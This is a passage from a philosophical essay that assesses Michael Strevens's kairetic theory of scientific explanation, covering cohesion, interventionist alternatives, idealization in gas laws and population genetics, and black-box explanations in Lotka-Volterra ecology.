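Hall then applies the official definition, which requires the entailment to be causal however the details are filled in. He replaces the statement that A fires with a complete physical description of the region A occupies, and puts everything else, including whatever C is doing, into the background conditions. Given that background, the laws of physics imply that if A's region is in this state, then two units of time later E's region will be in a particular state in which E fires. This conditional has the form that *Depth* requires of a causal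 law.

Strevens adds a condition that depends on which theory of causal influence one accepts. On the counterfactual theory, the exact state of the effect must depend on the exact state of the cause. Hall designed his example to meet this condition. A's radiation makes E fire green instead of red, so E's exact state would have been different if A had not fired. The definition therefore counts A as a cause of E's firing because A affects the colour. Strevens's earlier remark that a cause must play its role in every realizer doesn't exclude A, because A has some influence on E in all of them.

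Cohesion offers a possible solution. Hall's model leaves open whether C fires, so in some of its realizers the activity goes from C through D to E, and in others from A through B to E. If a neuron can only fire or stay silent, no series of small changes leads from one route to the other, so the model is not contiguous. The corresponding model for C can leave out A and B. Its activity always goes through D, so its realizers are contiguous. On this reasoning, C remains in the explanation and A does not.

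However, this solution depends on what the threads include. If they included the state of the entire network, the model for C would also split in two, since A fires in some of the model's realizers but not in others. To keep C, we have to include only the neurons that the model needs. The solution also depends on treating firing as all or nothing. Real nerve cells pass through intermediate voltages, so a standard of contiguity taken from fundamental physics might connect the two routes. Backup components in artificial networks raise a similar difficulty.

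Hall proposes to use similarity more directly. On his view, C is relevant to E because the events that connect them form a process very similar to many others, actual and possible, in which one neuron makes another fire. The chain of influence from A to E consists only of radiation, so it is not a process of that kind. If this is right, then in a theory of explanation we should first determine which causal processes are alike and only then which causes are relevant.

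### Who decides which causes are alike?

Strevens looks to fundamental physics for the standard of similarity, though in *Depth* he says only that differences between causes are "perhaps" to be found there. This is attractive because physics would fix the standard independently of anyone's interests. It would also keep the theory from being circular, since the theory would not rely on prior judgements about which explanations are good.

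Weatherson argues that this standard rejects good explanations in economics. His example comes from Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter's study of auctions for oil-drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Each firm made a single bid, and the highest bid won. Firms that already had rights to a neighbouring tract made large profits on average, while the others made almost none.

Hendricks and Porter explained this with a game for two bidders. The object for sale is worth x, which is between 0 and 1. The informed bidder knows x, and the uninformed bidder considers every value equally likely. In equilibrium, where neither bidder can gain by changing strategy alone, the informed bidder offers x/2 and the uninformed bidder offers a random amount between 0 and 1/2. The informed bidder's average profit is x²/2, and the uninformed bidder's is zero.

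For example, if x is 0.8, the informed bidder offers 0.4. Four-fifths of the rival's possible offers are lower, so the informed bidder wins 80 per cent of the time and gains 0.4 with each win, for an average profit of 0.32. If the uninformed bidder offers 0.4 without knowing x, the offer wins only when x is below 0.8. The average value in those cases is 0.4, so the uninformed bidder breaks even on average. Uninformed firms still have a reason to bid, because if they all stopped, an informed firm could win with a penny, and bidding would become profitable for them again.

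The game explains the profits only if firms bid as the equilibrium requires, and Weatherson lists several reasons why they might. The firms may be perfectly rational. They may fear that rivals will learn their strategies. Firms that bid differently may go out of business, or the firms may employ game theorists who bid as game theory recommends. Several of these reasons probably apply at once. The processes are physically very different, and nothing suggests that they form a contiguous set. The kairetic account therefore implies that Hendricks and Porter's explanation is not a good one, but Weatherson thinks it is.

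Weatherson considers three replies that *Depth* makes available. One is that some equilibrium explanations are cohesive, such as the explanation of why a ball released anywhere inside a basin comes to rest at the bottom. He thinks this explanation is cohesive only because the ball's possible paths are all rather alike, unlike the firms' routes to equilibrium.

Another reply treats the fact that firms reach equilibrium as part of the *framework*, the part of the causal story that an explanation presupposes and doesn't explain. Strevens does not count differences within the framework against cohesion. Weatherson finds this reply too defeatist, because game theory is supposed to explain why people reach an equilibrium and stay there.

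The last reply relies on the fact that we can refer to a mechanism without being able to describe it. "A thermostat keeps the room at an even temperature" can refer to the particular device in the room, and so to only one mechanism, even though it may seem to cover every kind of thermostat. But Hendricks and Porter were explaining an average over many firms, which may have reached equilibrium in different ways, so there is no single mechanism to refer to. Strevens acknowledges this risk for explanations of regularities and aggregates.

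Weatherson concludes that cohesion should be judged from the perspective of the science in which the explanation is given. Strevens (2012) answered his critics in *Replies to Weatherson, Hall, and Lange*. According to Rubenstein, Strevens defended a notion of cohesion based on fundamental physics in 2012, as he had in *Depth*, and applied it to whole trajectories from causes to effects. He seems, then, to have kept the standard that Weatherson and Hall both reject.

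Hall calls the appeal to physics hopelessly optimistic. He suggests that we group causal processes in whatever way best organizes our knowledge of causes, and he illustrates the value of organization with a sequence of numbers that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3. It looks confusing until we write it in rows of four and read down the columns:

| Column | Numbers | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | odd numbers |
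| Second | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | powers of two |
| Third | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) |
| Fourth | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | primes |

We now understand the sequence, although we have learned no special new fact about it. Hall thinks science pursues this kind of understanding too. He proposes that two processes count as similar if the best classification groups them together, and that the best classification is the one that yields informative, unified causal generalizations that are true of many cases.

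This standard could accept the oil auctions, because "firms tend to reach equilibrium" organizes a great deal of economic knowledge. It could also accept other behaviour that physically very different systems share. But Hall admits that nobody yet has a theory of what makes the organization of causal knowledge effective. The standard also creates a problem for anyone who agrees with Strevens that explanations are facts in the world, whether or not anyone knows them. If the best organization is the one that suits human minds, creatures with different memories or abilities might need a different one, and then different causes would be relevant for them. Hall could avoid this by defining effectiveness without reference to any particular kind of mind, but that would make the missing theory harder to develop.

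Rubenstein takes a position between the two. He holds that the special sciences already rely on objective facts about similarity that don't follow directly from fundamental physics. Psychologists who measure how strongly a neuron responds to different colours draw a smooth curve through a limited number of results, and a curve is smooth only relative to some ordering of the colours. In that ordering, red occupies one connected region, while red-or-green occupies two. He suspects that the laws involving properties determine these orderings. Red and orange, for instance, are similar because red and orange things affect light and visual systems in similar ways.

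He also imagines a discovery that counts against relying on physics. Suppose there are two fundamentally different kinds of photon, and only red and green things absorb one kind and reflect the other. Red-or-green would then be a natural physical category. But if a pigeon pecks after seeing a red tile, "the tile was red or green" still seems the wrong explanation, because the pigeon's eyes respond to colour and not to the kind of photon.

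Rubenstein acknowledges that he has no complete account of these orderings and calls finding one a research project. He also applies cohesion mainly to causes, whereas Strevens applies it to the processes that lead from them. Hall's two launches show the risk of looking only at causes, since launches that differ very slightly can break a window in quite different ways. Rubenstein has some sympathy with applying cohesion to whole processes and thinks his approach is compatible with doing so.

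### The interventionist answer

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) argues that interventionists, who judge causes by what would happen in an ideal experiment, can solve the problem without any standard of similarity. His main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and pecks at something scarlet. "Because it was red" explains the peck better than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

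The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall had objected that interventionists must prefer something more general still. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when tickled or offered food. If a good explanation covers as many of the conditions under which the pigeon pecks as possible, the best one should be "because it saw something red, or was tickled, or was offered food".

Blanchard replies that interventionists want to identify changes that would have prevented the outcome. "Because it was red" implies that changing the object to any other colour, and doing nothing else, would have prevented the pecking. That includes all the information in "because it was scarlet and not cyan", and more. The long list lacks some of the information in "because it was red". It implies only that the pigeon would not have pecked if it had seen nothing red, received no food and not been tickled. The list leaves open that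 tickling caused the pecking, in which case changing the colour would not have prevented it.

This shows only that the list isn't clearly better. Blanchard thinks it is worse because it misleadingly suggests that stopping the tickling might have prevented the pecking, when nobody was tickling the pigeon. He proposes a principle, *Specificity*, on which adding alternatives makes an explanation worse if intervening on them would not have been effective. In Sam's case, the principle favours "eggs" over "eggs or vodka", because taking away the eggs would have prevented the vomiting, but there was no vodka to take away.

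"Red" may cover many shades, but not tickling, because the shades exclude one another. Changing an object's colour to cyan rules out scarlet, crimson and every other shade of red at once, but it doesn't rule out somebody tickling the pigeon. Similarly, an explanation of a broken window may cover every speed above the minimum, because a rock has only one speed at a time, but it may not add a bomb, which could explode whatever the rock does. Sam's case shows how this requirement differs from contiguity. The possibility of having both eggs and vodka made "eggs or vodka" look contiguous, but on Blanchard's view it makes them separate causes.

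Preemption and overdetermination complicate the answer. Suppose a measure passes if at least one of two people votes for it, and both do. Changing one vote would not have stopped the measure, but each vote still seems to be a cause. Interventionists therefore consider what would have happened in other circumstances. If the second person had voted against the measure, changing the first person's vote would have stopped it.

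They disagree about which circumstances to allow. Blanchard cites a proposal by Christopher Hitchcock that allows only circumstances that leave everything on the path from cause to effect as it actually was. For Hall's neurons, this gives the result Hall wanted without a measure of similarity. If A had been silent, C, D and E would still have fired, and preventing C from firing would then have prevented E from firing, so C is a cause. To make E depend on A in the same way, we would have to silence C, but then B, which is on the path from A to E, would fire. Hitchcock's condition doesn't allow that change, so A is not a cause. Blanchard notes, however, that there is no consensus on the right condition.

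His solution also covers only single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, Blanchard thinks that a list of all the possible causes may be a good answer. Strevens would have to treat a list of unlike mechanisms as several explanations, because on his account the explanation of a regularity uses the same mechanism as the explanation of each instance.

Rubenstein objects that Specificity excludes good explanations along with bad ones. Suppose that it is raining hard in Cambridge while a pigeon somewhere else pecks at a red tile. "The tile is red" is logically equivalent to this disjunction:

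- The tile is red and it is raining in Cambridge, or
- the tile is red and it is not raining hard in Cambridge.

The two parts can be true or false in any combination. For example, both are true if the tile is red and the rain is light. In the actual situation, the statement about rain is true and the one about no hard rain is false. Making the true statement false while leaving the other false means changing the tile's colour, which would prevent the pecking, whereas making the false statement true would not. So the second part is an alternative that would not have been an effective place to intervene, like the tickling. Specificity then implies that "because the tile was red" is too general, and that a good explanation has to mention the weather in Cambridge.

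Blanchard could reply that nobody should divide redness in this way. Rubenstein agrees, but he thinks an interventionist needs a reason to accept colour and tickling as variables while rejecting these strange mixtures of colour and weather. Woodward has written that there must be some basis for deciding when to combine several variables into one. Rubenstein thinks cohesion is an important part of that basis.

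## How much accuracy may be given up for generality?

Cohesion limits which causes a single description may cover, while accuracy limits how far a description's consequences may depart from what happened. In the broken window example, the kernel was very general and still entailed exactly the right outcome. Other descriptions can become much more general only by entailing a slightly wrong outcome, and Strevens thinks this trade is sometimes worthwhile.

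A model is more general if it is true of a wider range of possible systems, and more accurate if what it entails is closer to the explanandum. When a model entails only a range of outcomes, Strevens compares the explanandum with the outcome in that range least like it, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Suppose that a kettle takes 180 seconds to boil. A model that entails "between 170 and 200 seconds" is 20 seconds off by this rule, even though the range includes the truth. A model that entails exactly 175 seconds is wrong, but only 5 seconds off. The rule prevents a model from gaining accuracy by being vague, since "between one second and one year" also includes the truth.

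Strevens's example of a worthwhile loss of accuracy is the orbit of Mars. The other planets pull on Mars and slightly alter its path, so they are difference-makers for its exact orbit. According to Potochnik, Strevens suggests leaving them out anyway, because a model without them is more general and comes very close to the right orbit. On this view, a slightly inaccurate model is better when the omitted influences are small and omitting them gives a clearer picture of the main causes. Strevens holds that the omitted difference-makers "literally make no contribution to our understanding" of the orbit.

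Potochnik objects that this breaks the theory's core link between making a difference and being relevant to an explanation. She also thinks that small influences sometimes belong in an explanation. The discovery of Neptune supports her. Astronomers found it in 1846 because Uranus was not quite where the pull of the known bodies should have put it. Her remedy is to let the questioner's interests determine the framework, the part of the story that an explanation presupposes. Someone who asks why Mars has its exact orbit, given the sun's pull, puts that pull in the framework and is asking about the other planets' influence.

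Strevens could defend the simple model without giving up any accuracy. He could say that it explains why Mars's orbit is close to a certain ellipse, provided the model states that all other gravitational pulls are weak. Explaining the exact orbit would still require including the other planets. Potochnik's objection therefore succeeds against the trade-off as a general rule but has little effect on the rest of the account.

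### A gas that nearly obeys Boyle's law

According to Boyle's law, the pressure of a fixed quantity of gas at a constant temperature is inversely proportional to its volume, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. The usual explanation treats the gas as *ideal*, meaning that its molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Their impacts on the walls of the container produce the pressure.

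Doyle, Egan and colleagues set out the modern derivation of Boyle's law in *Non-Factive Understanding*. If the molecules don't interact, the number of states available to each one is proportional to the volume V, so the number available to all N molecules together is proportional to V to the power N. The logarithm of that number is N ln V plus terms that don't involve V, so it grows at a rate of N/V as the volume grows. Multiplying this rate by the temperature T and a constant k gives the pressure, P = NkT/V, or PV = NkT. PV therefore stays the same if the temperature and the number of molecules do, which is Boyle's law.

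Real molecules do interact. Take 44 grams (one mole) of carbon dioxide at 25 °C in a 25-litre container, where its pressure is close to that of the atmosphere. Standard constants for the gas give these figures:

| What the model includes | Pressure (kPa) |
|---|---|
| Molecules without size or mutual forces (ideal gas) | 99.15 |
| Molecules with size but no attraction | 99.32 |
| Molecules with size and attraction (van der Waals equation) | 98.74 |
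| The real gas | about 98.66 |

The ideal model's pressure is about half a per cent too high. Squeezing the gas into 12.5 litres raises its pressure by a factor of 1.99, whereas Boyle's law gives 2.

If the explanandum is that the pressure roughly doubles, the size of the molecules and their attraction make no difference to it. If the explanandum is instead that the pressure in the larger container is 98.7 kPa, to the nearest tenth, the ideal gas model does not entail it, and the explanation must include both details. The molecules' own volume leaves them less room to move, which raises the pressure by 0.17 kPa, while their attraction lowers it by 0.58 kPa. The van der Waals equation, (P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT, represents attraction by a and molecular volume by b, and its result rounds to 98.7 kPa.

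For still more exact explananda, physicists can use a series called the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B depends on the interactions between pairs of molecules, C on triplets and D on groups of four. In the 25-litre container, pairs account for almost all of the half per cent, and triplets contribute only about one pascal. Triplets therefore matter when explaining the pressure to the nearest pascal, but not when explaining it to the nearest 100 pascals.

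The density of the gas matters too. In half a litre, the same carbon dioxide would have a pressure of nearly 5,000 kPa if it were ideal, but its real pressure is more than a fifth lower. At this density, attraction between the molecules is a difference-maker even for a fairly rough value for the pressure.

### Assumptions that everyone knows are false

A kernel for the rough version of Boyle's law needs only the true statement that the molecules' size and mutual forces have little effect on the pressure. Textbooks replace it with the false statement that the molecules have no size and exert no forces on one another. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an *idealization*. Idealizations look like a problem for Strevens, who requires every statement in an explanatory model to be true.

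Strevens holds that a good idealization misrepresents only influences that make no difference to what is being explained. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, he describes idealization as a way of communicating that these influences are irrelevant. A physicist who sets air resistance to zero when modelling a cannonball, for example, tells other physicists that air resistance is irrelevant to the ball's approximate path. By convention, scientists use extreme values such as zero or infinity where they can, so that nobody mistakes the falsehood for an error. The explanation consists of the difference-makers that the model describes correctly.

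Weatherson applies Strevens's approach to four competing petrol stations that share a corner and usually charge the same price. An economist might assume that customers can compare prices at no cost and always act to save money, and that all the petrol is equally good. A station that charged more than its rivals would then have no customers. None of these assumptions is quite true. If comparing prices cost nothing, for example, the stations wouldn't need such big signs. Weatherson takes Strevens to interpret "zero cost" as a cost within a fairly small range that includes zero. An explanation of the size of the signs requires a narrower range than an explanation of the prices.

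On this loose reading the economist's assumption is true, but in the paper on asymptotic idealization Strevens treats such assumptions as blatant falsehoods that convey a true message. Either way, the kernel includes only the fact that comparing prices costs little.

An idealization may be harmless even if it leaves out a great deal of activity. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, points out that gas molecules constantly collide with one another, and that these collisions hardly affect the product of pressure and volume but greatly affect how fast a gas spreads from an open container. He uses this example against the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that the success of models with perfectly rational people in some areas supported using them in others, such as discrimination in hiring. If an idealization works because an influence is irrelevant to one explanandum,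 its success is no evidence that the influence is irrelevant to another. Economists have to check again, unless they know why the influence was irrelevant and the same reason applies.

Even for Boyle's law, the interactions between molecules have some relevance. Doyle and colleagues note that a gas needs some interaction between its molecules to reach equilibrium, and that without equilibrium it has no well-defined pressure or temperature. Strevens could treat equilibrium as part of the framework, in which case the claim that collisions don't matter would be true only of a gas already in equilibrium.

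### Rice's objection

Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models do not fit Strevens's account. The account requires that we can separate what a model's true parts contribute from what its false parts contribute. It also requires that the true parts match the difference-makers and that the false parts distort only irrelevant influences. Rice thinks models often fail both requirements.

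The ideal gas is one of Rice's examples of a model that can't be divided into accurate and inaccurate parts. Physicists assume that the molecules move at random and that their velocities are statistically independent. They need these false assumptions to apply the central limit theorem, according to which the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Rice concludes that no separate, accurate part of the model does the explaining.

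This does show that one can't find the explanation by crossing out the false sentences in a textbook. But the kairetic procedure starts, at least in principle, from a true and detailed model of the gas, not the textbook one, and weakens it. The virial expansion suggests what the result might look like. For carbon dioxide in 25 litres, it is true that interactions change the pressure by less than one per cent. This implies that the gas nearly obeys Boyle's law, so we don't have to assume that the interactions are absent.

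Doyle and colleagues reply that deriving the ideal gas law from the virial expansion itself requires an idealization, a limit in which the volume and the number of molecules go to infinity. They are right about the exact law, but real gases obey it only approximately, and to explain the approximation it is enough to show that the corrections are small. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua 2026) supports Strevens more generally. It argues that the standard philosophical picture of removing idealizations is itself too idealized, and that scientists may have other ways to justify drawing conclusions about the world from a model.

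Rice also argues that idealizations often distort difference-makers, giving the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics as an example. Suppose a gene has two variants, with frequencies p and q. The model implies that the three possible combinations will have frequencies p², 2pq and q² in all later generations. If p is 0.6, these are 36, 48 and 16 per cent. The model assumes an infinitely large population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. Rice objects that *drift*, the effect of chance on which genes get passed on, makes a difference to every real population.

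Drift affects the exact frequencies in every real population, but that doesn't make it a difference-maker for every explanandum. When p is 0.6, a typical chance change in one generation is about 5 percentage points in a population of 50, and less than 0.04 points in a population of a million. A biologist explaining why about 36 per cent of a million animals have a certain combination can ignore one generation of drift. With only 50 animals, or over a very large number of generations, drift becomes a difference-maker, and the model explains the frequencies badly. Rice moves too quickly from the claim that drift always has an effect to the claim that it always makes a difference, an inference the kairetic account is meant to block.

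Phase transitions, such as the boiling of a liquid, are a more difficult case. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, explains that physicists model them by letting the number of particles go to infinity, because the equations for a finite number don't produce the sharp break between phases. He argues that this assumption distorts the process that causes the transition. It also allows physicists to use *renormalization*, a technique that repeatedly removes detail from the mathematical description and shows which details don't affect large-scale behaviour. Physicists need the false assumption here to find out what is irrelevant, so they can't be using it only to announce what they already knew.

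Strevens gives a partial answer, using the case of biologists who eliminate drift by assuming an infinite population. They can't put infinity into their equations, because a population with infinitely many animals of type A and infinitely many of type B has no definite proportion of type A. But they can consider a series of larger and larger finite populations. In his example, half of the animals are of type A, and the expected share in the next generation is 60 per cent. As the population grows, the likely results cluster more tightly around 60 per cent, and in the limit that result has a probability of one. Drift therefore matters less the larger the population is.

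He leaves the more complex cases from physics for another occasion. One could argue along the same lines that a real kettle boils even though it contains a finite number of molecules. We would then need to explain an extremely steep change, which finite models could produce without a mathematically sharp break. This argument would preserve the claim that truths about finite systems explain boiling, but it would not show that scientists idealize mainly to communicate what is irrelevant. On that point Rice has the stronger argument, at least for renormalization.

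Rice proposes instead that distorted models explain through *universality*, the fact that physically very different systems can behave alike on a large scale. In the *lattice gas* model, point particles jump between the nodes of a hexagonal grid in only six directions, yet together they reproduce much of the large-scale behaviour of real fluids. Strevens could reply that the grid and the fluid share some abstract difference-makers, such as the conservation of momentum when particles collide. But a description abstract enough to be true of both would cover very different physical processes, so his cohesion requirement might rule it out.

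### Does falsehood itself help?

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that idealizations aid understanding because they are false. She rejects *veritism*, the view that explanations must be true or approximately true. For example, biologists use game theory to explain why organisms of different species cooperate. They assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success, which ignores how genes work. Adding the genetics would make the explanation more accurate but less general, and would obscure a pattern that cooperation between governments also follows.

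She thinks veritism doesn't explain several features of science. Scientists keep using idealized models even when they have more realistic ones, and they use different models of the same thing for different projects. Their interests also influence which factors they idealize.

Strevens can account for much of this. On his view, a more realistic model may be a worse explanation because it includes details that make no difference, and two scientists with different interests may be explaining different things. He and Potochnik also largely agree about what an idealization communicates. She writes that the false assumption about strategies conveys that the real system of inheritance does not interfere with the pattern, which is close to saying that the details of inheritance make no difference. They disagree about whether the falsehood is part of the explanation or only a good way to convey it,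 and the answer depends on whether explanations are facts in the world or things that people give to one another. Potochnik acknowledges that a view like Strevens's remains possible and argues only that hers is more illuminating.

Doyle and colleagues compare the two ways of deriving the ideal gas law. The derivation that assumes no interactions is easier and makes it more obvious *that* interactions are irrelevant, while the one from the virial expansion shows more clearly *why*. They conclude that replacing the false assumption with something more accurate doesn't always improve understanding. This is compatible with Strevens's view that the explanatory facts are the same in both cases.

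Their example of liquid helium is more troublesome for Strevens. Physicists can treat the liquid as a gas of non-interacting atoms, although its atoms interact strongly. This model predicts that helium will condense into a special quantum state at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. Real helium becomes a *superfluid*, which flows without friction, at 2.17 degrees. Strevens could say that interactions make a difference to the temperature of the transition but not to whether it occurs. But on the standard theory, non-interacting atoms would not flow without friction even after condensing. So the idealized model may explain why helium condenses, but it leaves out the interactions, which are a difference-maker for superfluidity.

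### The missing exchange rate

Anyone who trades accuracy for generality needs a way to compare them. The reviewers for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complain that Strevens provides no measure of generality, accuracy or cohesion, and doesn't say how to combine the three into a single verdict.

In the carbon dioxide example, suppose the explanandum is that the pressure is exactly 98.66 kPa. The ideal gas model is off by 0.49 kPa and the van der Waals model by 0.08 kPa. Suppose also that the ideal gas model, read loosely, is true of more possible gases. To choose between the models, we would need to know how many more gases would make up for the extra error. Both models are true of infinitely many possible gases, so simple counting won't help, and Strevens provides no other measure.

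The objection has less force when a more general model entails the explanandum exactly. If one true model is an abstraction of another, it is true of every system the other is true of, so it is at least as general. For example, every rock with a momentum of exactly 5 kg m/s also has a momentum of at least 2 kg m/s, so we can tell that the second description covers more without a numerical measure of generality. This method can't rank two models when each covers some systems that the other doesn't, but it is enough for many of Strevens's examples.

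The lack of a rule for how much accuracy to trade for generality is therefore most serious when the procedure has to sacrifice accuracy. This is another reason to state the explanandum approximately and require the model to entail it in full. Someone still has to decide how approximate the explanandum should be, much as researchers who prune neural networks have to choose a tolerance.

The reviewers also find it plausible that Woodward's interventionist theory needs fewer details than Strevens's to account for how scientists explain things, and that it is at worst slightly less accurate. They suggest that if a completed version of Strevens's account allowed a large gain in generality to outweigh a small loss of accuracy, Woodward's theory might be better by Strevens's own standards.

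This argument is much weaker than the complaint about measurement. Strevens's standards apply to causal models of events and regularities, and a philosophical theory of explanation is not a causal model. Even if it were, the procedure compares a model only with its own abstractions, and Woodward's theory isn't an abstraction of Strevens's because it doesn't follow from it. Strevens also calls a model more general when it is true of a wider range of possible systems, which is not the same as needing fewer details. The reviewers could instead claim that philosophers should judge theories of explanation by similar standards, but they would then have to show that Woodward's gain in generality outweighs his loss of accuracy, which requires the measures they say are missing.

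## Does leaving out detail really make an explanation deeper?

People call an explanation deep either because it gets close to the physical processes behind an event or because it is very general, tracing the event to an abstract condition that a great many starting points would have satisfied. The first kind of depth seems to need more detail and the second less, but Strevens holds that the kairetic procedure serves both aims.

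The philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a ball in a basin, which Weatherson takes from *Depth*, shows how. Someone releases the ball at the inside lip, and it rolls back and forth until it stops at the lowest point. A record of its position at every instant would describe the underlying physical process, but would not show that the ball would have ended up in the same place from any other starting point. The rule "balls released in basins end up at the bottom" is general, but it leaves out the process.

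The procedure starts with a full physical description of the ball's motion and makes it less specific for as long as it still entails the ball's final position. This removes the starting point and the path. Roughly, it leaves the facts that gravity pulls the ball towards the lowest point from everywhere else in the basin, and that friction keeps taking energy from the ball, which never had enough to escape.

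Showing how friction arises where the ball touches the surface would then deepen the explanation. For Strevens, an explanation should therefore leave out details of the particular case, such as where somebody released the ball, if they made no difference, but include details of why the laws hold.

Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, measure depth by the range of interventions under which a generalization still holds. Galileo's law gives the speed of a body falling near the ground, but Newton's is deeper because it also gives what the speed would be if the Earth had a different mass or the body were much farther away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a generalization about one animal's neural circuit gets no deeper on this measure when biologists find the same circuit in other species, because the biologists learn nothing new about what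 the first animal's circuit depends on.

### One behaviour, many processes

Strevens's two aims are hardest to combine when very different processes produce the same behaviour. Describing those processes in detail takes several explanations instead of one, while a single general explanation covers processes so different that it violates his cohesion requirement.

The Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and their prey, are the standard example. In their simplest form, with x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators, they are:

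dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Without predators, the prey would multiply at rate a, and without prey, the predators would die out at rate d. The term bxy is the number of prey the predators kill per year, and cxy is the number of predators born as a result. In the model, kills are proportional to the number of possible encounters, so both terms contain xy.

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.02, c is 0.001 and d is 0.3. Neither population changes if there are 300 prey (d/c) and 30 predators (a/b). From other starting numbers, the populations rise and fall in cycles that average 300 and 30. Now suppose that hunters begin to kill both species at a rate of 0.1 per year. This lowers a to 0.5 and raises d to 0.4, so the average number of prey rises to 400 and the average number of predators falls to 25. The mathematician Vito Volterra used this kind of reasoning to explain why predatory fish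 made up a larger share of the Adriatic catch when the First World War interrupted fishing.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the predators catch their prey. Lions chase zebras and spiders trap flies, which are presumably very different physical processes. Strevens accepts that, as a result, "there is no single explanation of stability across the ecosystems in question" (quoted in Potochnik).

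Weatherson's oil auction has the same structure, since the firms may reach equilibrium by very different routes. Weatherson adds that game theory works well in evolutionary biology, where the players certainly aren't perfectly rational, so the routes to equilibrium can differ even more.

In physics, a fluid and a magnet can follow the same pattern near a critical temperature, although they have very little in common physically. Heating the right amount of carbon dioxide in a sealed vessel makes the liquid less dense and the vapour above it denser, until their densities become equal at about 31 °C. This is the *critical point*. Certain magnets, whose atoms can point in only two opposite directions, lose their magnetization at a critical temperature in a similar way. Near the critical point, the difference in density and the strength of the magnetization both shrink in proportion to the remaining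 temperature gap raised to a power of about 0.33, so each falls by about half when the gap becomes eight times smaller.

Physicists explain the match by renormalization, which shows that almost every difference between the fluid and the magnet is irrelevant to this behaviour. The number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the system are among the properties that do matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this looks much like Strevens's procedure, because it discards whatever makes no difference, but it doesn't obviously respect his cohesion requirement.

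This is awkward for Strevens, because he takes his standard of similarity from physics. He could reply that dimension and symmetry are also physical features, and that the fluid and the magnet share them. But his test of cohesion compares complete physical processes, and carbon dioxide molecules spreading apart look very different from atoms turning over in a crystal. If he counted shared symmetry as enough similarity, he would need to explain why "one of them eats the other" isn't enough in ecology.

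### Black boxes

Strevens handles such cases by moving part of the causal story into the framework that the explanation presupposes. Potochnik illustrates the idea with a man who survives a poisoning. The poison by itself did nothing to help him survive. But if we ask why he survived *given that* somebody had poisoned him, the poison becomes part of the framework, and an antidote becomes a difference-maker. Frameworks also explain why people usually treat oxygen as a background condition for a fire instead of one of its causes.

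A framework may contain a *black box*, a part of a system that an explanation describes only by its inputs and outputs. The Lotka-Volterra explanation treats predation as a black box, since it presupposes that one species preys on the other but doesn't describe how. Differences within a framework don't count against cohesion, so the explanation can cover both lions and spiders.

But Strevens regards such an explanation as second best. It becomes deeper when somebody shows how the predators in a particular place catch their prey, and deeper still when somebody explains that process. In a passage that Potochnik quotes, Strevens admits that full depth may require visits to many university departments, "finishing of course with the physics department".

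Strevens also admits the appeal of explanations that ignore the underlying mechanism. But he can't find a rule that would accept them as complete and still exclude "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window". Such a rule would have to judge similarity differently in different sciences, and he doesn't see how to write one. He therefore ranks black boxes low partly because he lacks an alternative, which is a weaker reason than a positive argument against them.

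What goes into the black box also matters. According to Weatherson, economists presuppose that firms are agents and leave it to other disciplines to explain how anything physical can be an agent. His complaint about the oil auctions was that economists can't also put the firms' reaching equilibrium into the box. Putting something in a black box can save a general explanation only if nobody is asking about that thing at the time.

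### Do frameworks make explanations better?

Potochnik argues that Strevens has the ranking backwards. She thinks frameworks often improve explanations because they set aside some causes so that people can understand the influence of others. Someone who learns that one pair of equations covers lions, spiders and fish has discovered a wide pattern in nature. Replacing the word "predator" with a physical description of one lion population would hide that pattern.

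Potochnik thinks Strevens's own treatment of regularities supports her. Suppose a piece of sodium reacts violently with water because its atoms hold their outermost electrons loosely, as the atoms of all alkali metals do. Strevens prefers an explanation that mentions alkali metals rather than sodium, because it identifies the more general pattern. She asks why the general pattern should count in chemistry but not in ecology, where the Lotka-Volterra equations cover a much more varied group.

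Strevens's answer, which Potochnik mentions in a footnote, is that a pattern of this kind should hold for a single reason. Alkali metals all hold an electron loosely because each has just one in its outermost shell. It is less clear that different predators obey the same equations for a single reason. They all eat their prey by definition, but it doesn't follow that their kills are proportional to xy.

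With the figures used above, each predator kills 6 prey a year when there are 300 prey. The equations would have each predator killing 60 if there were 3,000 prey and 600 if there were 30,000, but real predators get full. Whether the equations are roughly right for a given species depends on how much it can eat, how long it takes to handle each kill and how the prey hide. "One species preys on the other" presupposes too little to entail the equations, so the explanation has to include some of the detail in the box.

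Potochnik's main evidence is scientific practice. She argues that if explanations without frameworks were better, scientists should be trying to replace terms such as "fitness", "heritability" and "camouflage", which cover physically very different things, but they seldom do. She notes that Strevens himself approves of explaining Rasputin's death by the conspirators' decision to murder him, which leaves the method of killing in a black box.

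Recent work in ecology fits her description only partly. In *Lotka-Volterra pairwise modeling fails to capture diverse pairwise microbial interactions* (2017), Momeni, Xie and Shou built detailed models of two microbe species that affect each other through chemicals, then tried to summarize each model with an equation that includes only the two species. No single equation worked, even qualitatively. The right one depended on whether the microbes use up the chemical or can reuse it, and on whether they interact through one chemical or several.

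Mustri, Duan and Pawar (2025), in *Accuracy of the Lotka-Volterra model fails in strongly coupled microbial consumer-resource systems*, compared a many-species version of the Lotka-Volterra equations with a model that includes the resources microbes consume and exchange. In strongly coupled communities, the simpler equations misrepresented whether the species could live together, whether the community was stable and how it reacted to disturbance.

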